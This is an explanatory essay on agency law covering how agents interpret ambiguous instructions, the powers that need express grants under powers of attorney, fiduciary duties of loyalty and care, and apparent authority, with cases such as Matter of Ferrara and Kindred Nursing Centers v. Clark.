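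Judges can disagree about when an agent should have noticed a problem. In the 1920s a man named Hilton telegraphed his bank to stop payment on a check he had written. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong check number, and the bank paid the check. The Court of Appeal thought the mismatch should have prompted the bank to ask him. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had to take care in interpreting his instructions, but found that it had done so.

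Asking the principal also has drawbacks. Principals usually appoint agents to save time and attention, and an agent who asks about every decision saves neither. Bids close and prices move while the agent waits for an answer, and a principal who is at sea or has advanced dementia can't give one. On when an agent should ask, Goff mentioned only how obvious the ambiguity was and how much time there was. Presumably an agent should also ask more readily when the stakes are high or the act is hard to undo, but neither his remark nor section 2.02 gives a formula.

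Even an instruction to ask first can be ambiguous. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a High Court of Australia case, a New York paper manufacturer had a written agreement with its sales agents in Sydney that all contracts "shall be submitted for approval" to the company. In December 1903 the agents signed a contract in the company's name to supply paper for a newspaper. The company did not deliver, and when the buyers sued, it said it had never approved the contract.

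Chief Justice Griffith thought the approval clause could mean either that the agents could only pass on offers, with no contract until New York agreed, or that they could make provisional contracts, which would bind the company unless it objected. Citing *Ireland v Livingston*, he said that anyone who had acted on a reasonable reading of the clause should have the benefit of that reading, and that outsiders had an even stronger claim to this than the agent did. If the company knew about the contract and failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could treat its silence as approval.

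Another judge, Isaacs, pointed to a clause that let the company drop the agents if they sold less than 10,000 tons a year. He didn't explain why this mattered, but it would have been hard to sell so much paper if every buyer had to wait for a letter from New York. The court ordered a new trial without choosing between the readings. A principal who wants to keep the last word would do well to say what happens if he doesn't reply.

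### When circumstances change

An agent's authority can also end without any word from the principal. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when a change in circumstances would make a reasonable agent realize that the principal would now refuse permission to act. Examples in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) include the outbreak of war and an overnight doubling in the price of silver that an agent had been told to buy.

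To decide whether any authority is left, the agent again judges what the principal would now want, based on what the agent knows about the principal's purposes. A speculator who hoped to buy silver cheaply would probably want the agent to stop, but a manufacturer with orders for silver cutlery to fill by Friday might want the silver at almost any price. The test is what the agent *should* conclude, so an agent does not keep his authority by failing to check the price that morning.

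Section 3.09 gives a principal some protection against changes neither side foresaw, because an agent's authority can end when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. But this protection works only if the agent recognizes the change and stops. If he continues, a seller with no reason to suspect that his authority has ended may still be able to hold the principal to the purchase through apparent authority.

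Changed circumstances can also expand an agent's authority. If a storm takes the roof off the camel house while the menagerie's owner is abroad, the agent keeping the animals may hire a roofer because the repair is now necessary to their care, even though nobody had mentioned roofs.

### Where the principal has no wishes

All of this assumes that the agent can judge fairly accurately what the principal wants. A manager who has worked for the same owner for ten years probably can, but a trust company that takes over the affairs of someone it has met twice knows much less and may fall back on what most people would want. The Restatement allows for this by using the standard of a reasonable person in the agent's position, with the agent's knowledge. That standard is fair to the agent, but it means an act can be fully authorized even if this particular principal would have hated it.

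Asking what the principal would want helps least when the principal has no wishes on the matter. Suppose a biotechnology company offers the menagerie's manager an animal from a species it has brought back from extinction. The price is within her $100,000, but the company wants the right to take tissue from the animal for the rest of the animal's life. The owner has opinions about horses and snakes, but he has never thought about anything like this, and his opinion might depend on who explained the offer to him and how. If the manager asks herself what he would want, she may just attribute her own opinion to him.

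His general objectives don't help much either. He wants animals that visitors enjoy, at a price he can afford, acquired in a way he is comfortable with. She could use those aims to justify accepting the offer or turning it down. A court could later decide whether a reasonable manager would have believed she had authority, and so whether the purchase bound the owner, but that would not help her decide at the time.

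If she can reach him, she should ask, and he will need to understand the decision because he will be making it himself. If she can't, refusing could also make the choice for him, however cautious it seems, because the company may sell the animal to someone else.

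## Which choices does a general grant leave out?

A woman signs a power of attorney that lets her son do anything with her property that she could do herself. He can sell her house to a stranger, but in most American states he can't give it to his sister, even if he honestly believes his mother would want that, because the document doesn't expressly mention gifts. An agent usually works out what the principal would want and acts on it, but some choices also require express authority.

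### Reading the document narrowly

Powers of attorney are one kind of agency. Watts and Zakreski (2006) suggest that, apart from convenience and custom, the reason to discuss them separately is the distinct body of law that has grown up around them. Under one of its rules, strict construction, courts read the document narrowly and treat an act as unauthorized unless the words grant the power expressly or necessarily imply it. The Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, stated the rule this way in 1893. If a landlord's power of attorney lets an agent collect rents, pay taxes on an apartment building and "do all other acts," the closing words would cover hiring a plumber but probably not mortgaging the building, because courts read general words in light of the specific powers that come before them.

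This is nearly the reverse of the rule in the Mauritius sugar case, where the ambiguity was resolved in the agent's favor because the principal had written an unclear letter. The difference makes some sense because a bank or a buyer can ask to see a power of attorney, and the agent may have supplied the form. The sugar merchant could also write a clearer letter next time, whereas a principal with dementia can't correct the document. But under strict construction, a family may discover that the document lacks a necessary power only when it is too late for the principal to add it.

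### The list in the Uniform Act

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act takes a different approach. Under section 201, a principal who grants authority to do everything she could do gives her agent very wide powers over real estate, investments, businesses, lawsuits and taxes. The agent can mortgage her home or liquidate her company. Eight acts, however, need an express grant:

- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime
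- making a gift
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, under which a co-owner's share passes to the other owner at death
- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else
- giving up the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, which keeps paying after one spouse dies
- exercising powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for other people and is allowed to delegate
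- disclaiming property, for example by refusing an inheritance (states may leave this one out).

Even an express grant fails if another binding document forbids the act, as when a trust allows only its creator to amend it.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws chose these acts because of the risk they pose to the principal's property and estate plan. Its 1988 model form had let an agent with general authority over insurance name the beneficiary of a policy, and the 2006 Act removed that power from the general authority. Before drafting the Act, the commissioners consulted a survey with 371 responses from lawyers' groups in 44 jurisdictions. More than 70 percent of respondents agreed that a power of attorney should have to state gift-making authority expressly.

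The list also makes up for a protection that the Act removes. Banks and other outsiders must generally accept a notarized power of attorney, and they don't have to investigate what the agent is doing. Because a bank might not question the agent, the drafters wanted the principal to consider the riskiest powers when she signs.

If an agent with authority to make gifts is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant, he can't use that authority to benefit himself or anyone he is legally bound to support unless the document also allows it. A neighbor with only a power to make gifts can't give himself the principal's car, but a husband can continue the couple's yearly gifts to the family, including those to himself.

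Michigan's version took effect on July 1, 2024, and Miller Canfield's *Michigan's Uniform Power of Attorney Act Goes into Effect Today* (2024) counts it as the 31st state to adopt the Act, along with the District of Columbia. Recording Law's *Power of Attorney by State* (2026) still lists Michigan as the most recent. The National Notary Association's *MI House Bill 4644* puts the number at nearly 40, which probably includes some states with looser adaptations. The states' lists also vary a little. Maine's, which FindLaw reproduces, adds authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications.

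### When naming the power is not enough

In *Matter of Ferrara* (2006), the New York Court of Appeals considered a document that did name the power. George Ferrara was a retired stockbroker in Florida with no wife or children. In June 1999 he signed a will that left his entire estate to the Salvation Army and stated that he was making no provision for any relative. He reaffirmed it in August. In December he went into the hospital, and his nephew Dominick came to help.

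Dominick brought Ferrara to New York on January 15, 2000, malnourished and seriously ill. Ten days later Ferrara signed the state's standard power of attorney, appointing Dominick and Dominick's father, John, as his agents. The printed form allowed gifts of up to $10,000 a year to each of the principal's closest relatives, which did not include brothers or nephews. A typed addition, which Ferrara initialed, let the two men make gifts to themselves "without limitation in amount."

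In the weeks before Ferrara died on February 12, Dominick transferred about $820,000 of his uncle's assets to himself, including IBM stock and roughly $300,000 in cash. He later testified that he couldn't recall what had happened to the cash. The Salvation Army learned of the will only because a Florida doctor contacted Ferrara's lawyer about an unpaid bill.

Two lower courts sided with Dominick, but the New York Court of Appeals unanimously reversed. New York's statute defined the gift power as covering gifts that the agent reasonably considers to be in the principal's best interest, including gifts that reduce taxes. A principal could add to the form, but the court held that such additions were not "an escape hatch from the statute's protections." The typed clause had removed the $10,000 cap and added recipients, but the gifts still had to carry out the principal's financial, estate or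 tax plans. Nearly impoverishing the principal for his agent's benefit, against a will he had signed months earlier, did not meet that requirement.

Dominick insisted that his uncle had wanted him to have everything. If he was right, the decision defeated the wishes of a man the trial judge had found competent. But the only other person said to have heard those wishes was Dominick's wife, and the lawyer who notarized the document did not remember anyone using the word "gift." A competent principal can also make a gift or sign a new will himself. Under the best-interest rule, a court need not decide whether to believe the one person who profited, but the rule is hard on a dying man who wants his nephew to have the money and can't get to the bank.

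The decision rested mainly on New York's statute as it then stood, and another state could treat the same words differently. Under the Uniform Act, an agent with express authority to make gifts still has some duties that the document can't remove. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 398* (2026) restates the duty to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them. A court applying that rule to Dominick would have had to decide what he knew of the principal's expectations.

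Cases are easier to decide when the document doesn't mention gifts. In *Matter of Culbreth* (2008), New York judges voided deeds giving away three properties solely because of that omission. Agents therefore have a motive to argue that a transfer wasn't a gift, as those in *Matter of Maika* (Justia) did. Under an older New York rule quoted in *Maika*, courts presume such a gift improper unless someone clearly shows that the principal intended it.

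English law is stricter about gifts, because the donor can't lift the limits even by expressly granting the power. Under section 12 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an attorney may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, to people connected with the donor. The attorney may also give to charities that the donor supported or might have been expected to support. Each gift must be reasonable for the size of the estate, and the donor can restrict gifts further. A larger gift needs a court's approval, under a statutory power quoted in the Court of Protection's *Re Public Guardian's Severance Applications* (2023).

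Much the same rule applied to the older enduring powers. Sher (2000), in *Re W (Enduring Power of Attorney)*, had little sympathy for an attorney who had overlooked it, because the form she signed mentioned her limited power to benefit others. The case also established that attorneys could not make gifts to reduce inheritance tax without the court's approval.

New York's legislature, by contrast, had named saving tax as a proper reason for gifts. Inheritance tax comes due after the donor's death, so her heirs keep the saving, while she gives up money she might have needed for her care. Whether a gift is in her interest depends on how much she wants to leave them, and an attorney who is also an heir is badly placed to judge that.

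### Choices nobody else can make

A principal can't delegate some choices, however clearly the document is worded. For example, an agent can't make the principal's will. One reason is that a will takes effect when its maker can no longer dispute it, and the formalities exist to prove that the choice was the maker's own. Another is that an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies. English law lets someone else sign a will for a person too weak to hold a pen, but the signer decides nothing and must sign in that person's presence and at their direction.

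In 1944 the House of Lords took a similar view of a will that itself left the choice to others. Caleb Diplock had left the rest of his estate to whatever "charitable or benevolent" objects his executors selected. The gift failed because, as Viscount Simon explained, a testator must dispose of his property himself and can't have his executors do it for him unless the gift is purely for charity.

The Mental Capacity Act also does not permit an attorney, or anyone else, to consent to marriage or sexual relations on behalf of a person who lacks capacity, or to decide how that person votes. These decisions matter largely because the person makes them. A few American states allow weddings by proxy, and in Montana a friend can stand in at the ceremony for an absent soldier, but the soldier has already chosen whom to marry.

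The rule about wills is less protective than it looks. An American agent with the right express powers can put the principal's house into a trust and change the beneficiary of her retirement account, which may leave very little for her will to cover. In England, the Court of Protection can make a will for someone who lacks capacity. So one person can decide where another's property goes after death, but a private agent can't do it by writing a will.

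### When can a court demand express words?

In 2008 Joe Wellner and Olive Clark moved into a Kentucky nursing home. Wellner's wife and Clark's daughter, who held powers of attorney for them, signed the admission papers. These included agreements to send any claim against the home to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Both residents died the next year. Their estates sued, alleging that poor care had killed them, and the home invoked the agreements.

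Wellner's document let his wife "institute legal proceedings" and make contracts about property, and the Kentucky Supreme Court held that neither phrase covered arbitration. Clark's document let her daughter handle "all matters" affecting her "in any possible way," and the court conceded that this wording did cover arbitration. But it refused to enforce Clark's agreement too. The court said that because the state constitution calls the right to a jury trial "sacred," an agent could give up that right only if the document expressly allowed it.

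The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule about express wording in *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), by seven votes to one. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked what else Kentucky's rule would apply to. Agents there could apparently settle a lawsuit, or agree to a trial without a jury, under general wording. They could sell the principal's furniture, even though the constitution also protects property. She called the Kentucky court's examples, such as consenting to an arranged marriage or binding the principal to servitude, "utterly fanciful."

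The advocacy group Public Citizen had supported the residents. According to its *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark*, the group argued that federal law promotes arbitration only between people who have agreed to it, and that state agency law should settle whether they have. This argument is good where the document is unclear, but weaker for Clark, because the Kentucky court had already found that her words were broad enough.

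The U.S. Supreme Court left states free to adopt new rules in arbitration cases, provided that the rules apply generally. It ordered enforcement of Clark's agreement and sent Wellner's case back because the rejected rule might have influenced the Kentucky court's reading of his document. The Kentucky court kept to its narrow reading. Wellner's family could therefore sue in court while Clark's had to arbitrate, because of phrases that neither resident is likely to have chosen with arbitration in mind.

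### What the reserved choices have in common

Choices that need express authority, or that the principal must make in person, tend to be hard to undo, to benefit the agent, to defeat plans the principal has already made, or to be personal. Each of these features explains only some of the rules.

Under the Uniform Act, general authority over real estate allows an agent to sell the family home, even though a sale is about as hard to undo as anything an agent does. Singapore's standard form does ask donors about it separately. The agent needs express authority to change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, although this takes only one form and can be reversed with another while the principal is alive. This is probably because a sale brings in money that still belongs to the principal, at a price that relatives or a judge can check. A change of beneficiary brings her nothing, and her family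 may not hear of it until after she dies.

Benefit to the agent explains the result in Ferrara's case and the limit on the neighbor with the car, but not why an agent needs express authority to give money to the principal's favorite charity. It also doesn't explain the rule against delegating, which seems to rest on the principal's choice of a particular person. For example, a mother who trusts her son's judgment has not agreed to rely on his business partner's.

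Most of the Uniform Act's list is easier to explain as protecting the principal's settled plans, since trusts, survivorship rights and beneficiary designations all determine who gets her property when she dies. But an ordinary sale can upset a plan too. If the mother's will leaves the house to her daughter and the son sells it, under the traditional rule the daughter gets nothing in its place. The Uniform Probate Code, another model statute, lets the sale stand but gives the daughter a sum equal to the net sale price if the mother had lost capacity. If the son gave the house away, the daughter could not be compensated this way because there would be no sale price to pass on.

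A general grant leaves out marriage and voting because those choices are personal, which perhaps also explains Maine's rule about private messages. It does not explain Justice Barrett's example, in which an attorney with a general power could have a dog put down.

Arbitration fits the four features poorly. Clark's daughter gained nothing by signing the agreement, and it didn't change her mother's estate plan. The Kentucky court relied instead on the importance of the right to a jury, but importance is hard to use as a test because agents give up the same right whenever they settle a lawsuit. A principal who wants to keep that right can still state in the document that her agent may not agree to arbitration.

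## What protects a principal who cannot specify the right choice?

A principal can reserve a choice for herself only if she thinks of it before she signs. The agent decides everything else within the grant, and she may not know what a good decision would look like. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, finds a problem with each obvious way to protect her. She could limit the agent's discretion, but that would also stop him from doing useful things. She could watch him closely, but people often hire agents for skills they lack themselves, so they can't tell whether the work is being done well. Results are also an unreliable measure of the agent's work. If a house fails to sell, the agent may have been lazy, the owner may have set the price too high, or the market may have slumped.

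Paying the agent by results helps only partly. Suppose a real estate agent earns a 5 percent commission, and $100 worth of extra effort would raise the sale price by $1,000. The owner would want him to make the effort, but his share of the increase is only $50, so he would lose $50 by making it. Their interests would match completely only if he bought the house himself, and then he would no longer be her agent.

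Fiduciary duties leave the agent free to act and let the principal challenge the decision afterwards. A court can then judge, knowing the facts, whether the agent acted for the principal's benefit, and the agent knows from the start that this may happen. The principal doesn't need to have foreseen the decision, but she does need to find out about it, which is often where this protection is weak.

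### The manager's own giraffe

To the general duty of loyalty in section 8.01, the American Law Institute's Restatement adds four narrower duties in sections 8.02 to 8.05. For the manager of the menagerie, they mean roughly this:

- She may not accept a free holiday from the dealer who sells the menagerie its tapirs (§ 8.02).
- She may not be the other party to the menagerie's transactions, or represent the other party (§ 8.03).
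- She may not run or help a rival menagerie while she works for the owner, though she may prepare to open one after she leaves (§ 8.04).
- She may not use the owner's trucks or his confidential records for her own purposes or anyone else's (§ 8.05).

As DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, points out, these duties bind even an agent who has no discretion at all.

Deborah DeMott, who was the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the Restatement, gives the example of a manager who has authority to choose a menagerie's animals and also has a collection of her own. The manager buys the menagerie a giraffe from her collection without telling the menagerie's owner where it came from. She has breached her duty even though the giraffe is healthy and the price is what any other seller would have charged.

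The owner was relying on her judgment as a buyer, but she was also the seller. She may have bought the giraffe because the menagerie needed one or because she wanted to sell hers, and she might have bargained harder with a stranger or checked the animal's teeth more closely. She may sincerely believe that she would have made the same purchase from anyone, and she may be right. But the owner can't check, because he hired her partly so that he wouldn't have to know about giraffes. Section 8.03 therefore forbids her to take both sides of the sale, whether or not the bargain is fair.

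Loyalty can thus partly substitute for foresight. The owner did not have to anticipate a giraffe or write a clause about his manager's private collection, because the manager only had to know that the animal was hers. Even if managers in the trade often sell to their own employers, she could not use that custom as a defense if the owner had not known of it.

A federal court in Florida considered a similar problem in *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016). A man had hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent found one called Vorst, but withheld important facts about the horse's history and didn't disclose that he was also working for its owner. Vorst proved untrainable. When the buyer sued, the agent argued that the law treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows, so the buyer could not claim that anyone had misled him. The court rejected this argument because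 the rule protects outsiders who deal with the agent, and an agent can't use it against his own principal.

### Why the owner need not prove a loss

The buyer of Vorst could point to a bad horse as evidence of his loss, but nothing is wrong with the menagerie owner's giraffe. To prove a loss, the owner would have to show what a loyal manager would have done instead, which he couldn't specify when he hired her. Three remedies don't require this proof. He may be able to cancel the purchase, he can require the manager to hand over any gain she made through the breach (disgorgement), and a court may order her to forfeit some of her pay.

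Disgorgement leaves an agent with less to gain from hiding a conflict of interest, because she has to give up the profit. If the manager had to pay only for harm, she could keep the profit from every secret deal that caused none. Sitkoff argues that disgorgement pushes an agent either to avoid the conflict or to disclose it so that the principal can decide.

Making the agent repay her profit can't be the whole answer, because some secret deals never come to light. If the owner discovers one deal in four and the manager repays only her profit on that one, she keeps the profit from the other three. Making her forfeit pay as well can add a penalty. Forfeiture may also be the only practical remedy when the agent made no profit and the principal can't prove any harm, and a court can easily calculate the amount from the payroll.

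DeMott calls forfeiture the more controversial remedy, because the principal may get useful work for nothing, and an employer might threaten it to stop a former employee from asserting legitimate rights. In *Phansalkar v. Anderson Weinroth & Co.*, an adviser at a small investment bank worked on four transactions in his last eighteen months there, and in three of them he took investment opportunities for himself without the bank's consent. The bank didn't pay him deal by deal, so a federal appeals court measured the forfeiture by how long he had been disloyal. He was also liable for the profits. Older authority sometimes made forfeiture automatic, but recent decisions leave it to the judge's discretion. Discretion seems right in the giraffe case, where taking a year's salary from an otherwise excellent manager would be harsh.

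### Care, obedience and information

A loyal agent can still be incompetent. Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from an agent who claims special skill. This helps a principal who couldn't have made the choice herself, because the court can compare her agent with other agents. It doesn't guarantee a good result, and under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent who has breached no duty isn't liable merely because the principal's property falls in value. The owner who dislikes the tapirs his manager chose has no claim if she chose them sensibly, but he might have one if she never asked whether they were ill.

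Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott treats obedience as a distinguishing feature of agency. Obedience keeps the agent's discretion under the principal's control, since the manager may choose the animals only until the owner tells her which to buy. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached this duty by departing from the board's directions when hiring a second-in-command.

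The same executive may also have broken her duty to inform the board, by withholding changes to the new officer's pay package. A board that doesn't know about a change can't tell her to reverse it. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that are material to the agent's duties, including facts about the agent's own conduct. The agent need not pass on information that the principal doesn't want, or that the agent owes someone else a higher duty to keep secret. Corporate directors have less freedom to refuse information, because they themselves owe duties to the company.

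Section 8.12 requires an agent to keep the principal's property separate from anyone else's, keep records, and account for money and property that comes in and goes out. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent must keep records unless the power of attorney says otherwise, but doesn't have to send regular accounts to anyone. If the principal or another entitled person asks for the records, the agent has 30 days to provide them or explain in writing why more time is needed. An agent who explains the delay gets another 30 days. Michigan's version of the Act makes reasonable record-keeping a duty that the power of attorney can't remove.

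### Consenting to a disloyal act

The manager could have lawfully sold her giraffe if she had asked first and met the conditions in section 8.06, which come close to informed consent.

When she asks for consent, the manager must act in good faith and deal fairly with the owner. She must also disclose the material facts that she knows, has reason to know, or should know would reasonably affect his judgment. She would presumably have to tell him that she owns the giraffe, and perhaps that she had been trying to sell it for two years. Saying only that she "has a contact with giraffes" would not be enough.

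His consent must also be specific. It can cover one particular deal, or a defined kind of deal that is likely to arise in her normal work for him. The owner could approve the deal for this giraffe. If the manager is known to breed animals, he could probably also agree in advance that she may sell animals from her own herd to the menagerie at an independent valuer's price. A clause letting her put her own interests first whenever she likes would fail, because it specifies no type of transaction.

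The manager need not disclose facts that the owner has indicated he already knows or does not wish to know. He might not care, for example, what she originally paid for the giraffe. His consent can be valid even though he has chosen to remain partly ignorant, but he still has to know what kind of transaction he is approving. She must also still deal with him fairly and in good faith, so she could hardly use his lack of curiosity to sell him a giraffe she knew was dying.

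In *Ratification*, DeMott contrasts this with consent to representation itself, which can be general enough to cover everything an agent does on the principal's behalf. The difference makes sense. The owner can leave an unforeseen purchase to the manager because she has to make it for his benefit. If she is buying from herself, he can no longer rely on that, so he needs to look at the transaction himself, or at least at the kind of transaction.

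### Known expectations first, then best interest

Powers of attorney need a rule for when the principal can't answer the agent's questions. Section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires the agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and within the authority granted. The power of attorney can't remove these duties.

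If a mother has always paid her grandson's rent, and her son, acting as her agent, knows she expects this to continue, he should not stop the payments simply because she would be richer without them. (He still needs whatever express authority her state requires for gifts.) He asks what would be best for her only when he doesn't know what she expects. The drafters put her expectations first because this better protects the self-determination of someone who can no longer decide.

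The principal need not write her expectations down, and she may be wise not to. *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (Whitton, 2013), written by the Reporter for the Uniform Act, describes a client named Douglas who wants his wife to be his agent. The couple have paid toward one son's house, their daughter's law school and their other son's legal bills after a drunk-driving offense, and they adjust their estate plans to even things out among the three children. Douglas trusts his wife to go on doing this. A list of instructions would fix his wishes as of the day he signed and make it harder for her to respond when the children's needs change.

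The difficulty arises if his wife dies and his elder son takes over. The parents have kept the amounts secret, the two brothers don't get along, and Douglas hasn't told this son about the appointment. The son has the same duty to follow his father's expectations, but he doesn't know them. He would have to fall back on his father's best interest, which might not include paying for anyone's law school. A rule based on known expectations depends on how well the agent knows the principal, so a letter from Douglas would help a great deal.

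Family agents also tend to have conflicts of interest. A son acting for his father, for example, may inherit whatever his father doesn't spend. Traditional agency law required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Under the Act drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, however, an agent who acts carefully for the principal's best interest isn't liable just because he benefits too. If the son repairs the roof of a house that he and his father own together, his own benefit from the repair doesn't by itself make him liable. Without some such rule, many relatives could hardly serve as agents.

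### Changing the instructions or ending them

The principal can also step in before anything goes wrong. The owner of the menagerie can tell the manager to stop looking at giraffes, cancel an order he gave yesterday, or take back the checkbook. Under section 3.10, he can revoke her authority whatever their agreement says, and the revocation takes effect when she has notice of it. If he promised to keep her for five years, he may owe her damages, but she can't insist on continuing to act for him. Chief executives' employment contracts often set in advance what the company must pay if it dismisses them.

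A "power given as security" is an exception. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell pledged shares if the borrower fails to repay. The borrower ordinarily can't revoke that power, since it would be useless to the lender if he could. But the lender holds the power for its own protection, and section 3.12 treats it as distinct from an agent's authority.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority without knowing the right choice. The menagerie's owner may not know which animals to buy and still notice that he no longer trusts the person buying them. But revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and a principal who hears nothing has no reason to revoke. The agent's duties to inform and account therefore matter even to a principal who couldn't evaluate each decision.

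### When the principal can no longer watch

Principals can revoke a power of attorney at any time unless they are incapacitated, according to a notice in the Maine Legislature's bill adopting the Uniform Act. Many principals therefore lose this protection just when they begin to need it. Under a durable power, other people then have to monitor the agent.

Section 116 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a wide group ask a court to interpret a power of attorney or review the agent's conduct. The group includes the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, beneficiaries of the estate plan, caregivers, government agencies that protect vulnerable people, and anyone asked to accept the document, such as a bank. If the principal objects, however, the court must dismiss the case unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power of attorney. For example, if a mother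 has that capacity and her son manages her money as her agent, she can stop her daughter from having a court review his conduct.

A much smaller group can demand to see the agent's records. It includes the principal, a guardian or conservator (someone a court appoints to manage her affairs), and a protective agency, but not a worried daughter. The drafters set this limit to protect the principal's financial privacy. The daughter can still go to court, but she may have little more than suspicion to go on. In Ferrara's case, the charity named in the will learned of it only by chance.

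If a court appoints a conservator, the agent must answer to that person as well. Under the 1979 uniform statute, the conservator could revoke the power as the principal could have. Out of respect for the principal's choice, the 2006 Act instead keeps the agent in place unless the court limits, suspends or ends the agent's authority. The court's power to call for accounts and give directions, which reassured the judge in JG's case, is a similar backup.

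Some protections don't depend on anyone applying to a court. A spouse's authority as agent ends when either spouse files for divorce, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. An agent who discovers that a co-agent is stealing must notify the principal, or act to protect her if she is incapacitated. An agent who fails to do so is liable for the foreseeable harm that doing so would have prevented. An agent who violates the Act must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation. This liability deters an agent who has money and expects someone to check, but it is less useful against one who has already spent everything.

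### Can a principal give up loyalty altogether?

In a 1993 article, Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, argued that fiduciary duties are essentially contract terms. People who hire agents can't write instructions for every situation, so the law supplies the terms they would have chosen if they could have bargained easily. If the duties exist to carry out the parties' bargain, the parties should be free to choose different terms.

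The best argument for this view is that loyalty has drawbacks, and the people involved may know better than a judge whether its benefits outweigh them. For example, a seller's contract with an art auction house commonly lets the house cancel a sale if it decides in good faith that a wrong attribution could make it liable to the buyer. The seller may lose the sale of a painting she believes is genuine. But buyers will probably pay more at a house that stands behind its catalog, so a rule forbidding the arrangement could leave sellers worse off. The contract view also explains why duties differ so much from one relationship to another.

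DeMott accepts that parties can narrow an agency by leaving some matters outside it, as the auction house does. They can also create a relationship with no fiduciary duties, but in her view that relationship is not agency. She also holds that a disclaimer of those duties fails if the rest of the agreement still has one person acting on another's behalf and under the other's control. Her best argument is that an agent can change the principal's legal position and interprets the principal's instructions in light of the duty of loyalty. Without that duty, "buy whatever animals you see fit" would no longer mean buying animals for the owner's benefit, and the manager could fill the menagerie from her own barn while following his words exactly.

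Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that this is only a dispute about a label, since the parties may still make the contract under another name. But the label determines which powers and protections come with the relationship. The exception for security powers supports DeMott, because the law lets someone hold a power over another person's affairs for the holder's own benefit only for a limited purpose, such as protecting a lender's claim.

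The Uniform Act only partly supports the contract view, because it preserves much of the agent's loyalty even if the document doesn't mention it. A document can change the duty of loyalty, and a principal can excuse an agent from liability for some breaches. But she can't remove the duty to follow her expectations or serve her best interest, or excuse a breach that is dishonest, improperly motivated or recklessly indifferent to her interests.

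Sitkoff, who broadly shares the economic approach, thinks it can explain these compulsory duties, although committed contractarians have struggled to do so. These duties protect principals who may not realize what they are giving away, and they let outsiders know what sort of relationship they are dealing with.

In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (Delaware Courts, 2023), investment funds had promised not to sue over certain sales of a company, even for breach of fiduciary duty, and then sued over one. The judge held that every fiduciary relationship has a "nucleus of other-regarding loyalty" that parties cannot remove without ending the relationship, though they can adjust its scope. Hinckley Allen explains that such a waiver must be reasonable and about as specific as the advance authorization that trust or agency law would accept. The judge upheld this waiver, partly because it covered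 only defined types of sale. According to *Chancery Court Highlights Tension Between Freedom of Contract and Corporate Fiduciary Duties* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), it could not protect a fiduciary who had intentionally done wrong.

The contract view is strongest for parties like these funds, who knew what sort of sale they were agreeing to and could price the risk. It is much weaker for a principal who appoints an agent because she can't foresee or judge the choices ahead. She can't tell how much a general waiver of loyalty would harm her, because the harm depends on those same choices.

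## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority?

An agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the agent is being loyal or obedient. In 1863 an agent bought 144 bales of cotton for his principal at 40 cents a pound. The principal had told him to pay an average of 30 cents and to leave ownership with the seller until the cotton reached Memphis. Ninety bales burned before anyone could load them onto a boat, and the seller wanted payment.

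The agent is the obvious person to pay, but Rasmusen (2004) points out in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* that such agents are often too poor or have disappeared. The loss then falls either on a principal who had forbidden the deal or on a seller who didn't know it was forbidden. In the cotton case, *Butler v. Maples* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court made the principal pay.

### What an outsider can rely on

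Apparent authority explains this result. Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement require the outsider's reasonable belief in the agent's authority to be traceable to the principal's "manifestations." Sending the cotton buyer out to buy cotton was such a manifestation, and sellers could reasonably assume from it that he was allowed to pay the market price on the usual terms. In an 1891 article quoted in Barnes (2021), Oliver Wendell Holmes observed more generally that when a principal employs an agent, the public naturally takes the agent to have certain powers.

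The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries, likewise rules out apparent authority that rests only on the agent's own acts. Unlike section 2.03, it also requires the outsider to have relied on the principal's conduct and been harmed as a result.

In *Hill v Harris*, an English case summarized by isurv, a tenant hired an estate agent to find a subtenant. The agent told the eventual subtenant that he could sell confectionery and tobacco on the premises, though the head lease prohibited this without the head landlord's consent. The subtenant sued the tenant and lost, because hiring an agent to find a subtenant does not suggest that the agent may make binding promises about what the lease allows.

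Suppose a literary agent could negotiate for an author but not sign. The author mailed him a letter allowing him to sign a publishing contract, and he signed it before the letter arrived. He had no actual authority to sign, because he couldn't base a belief that he was authorized on a letter he hadn't read. The publisher hadn't read the letter either, so it can't support apparent authority. If the author had told the publisher a month earlier that her agent "handles everything," that remark might bind her. Otherwise she isn't bound by the contract, even though she, the agent and the publisher all wanted it.

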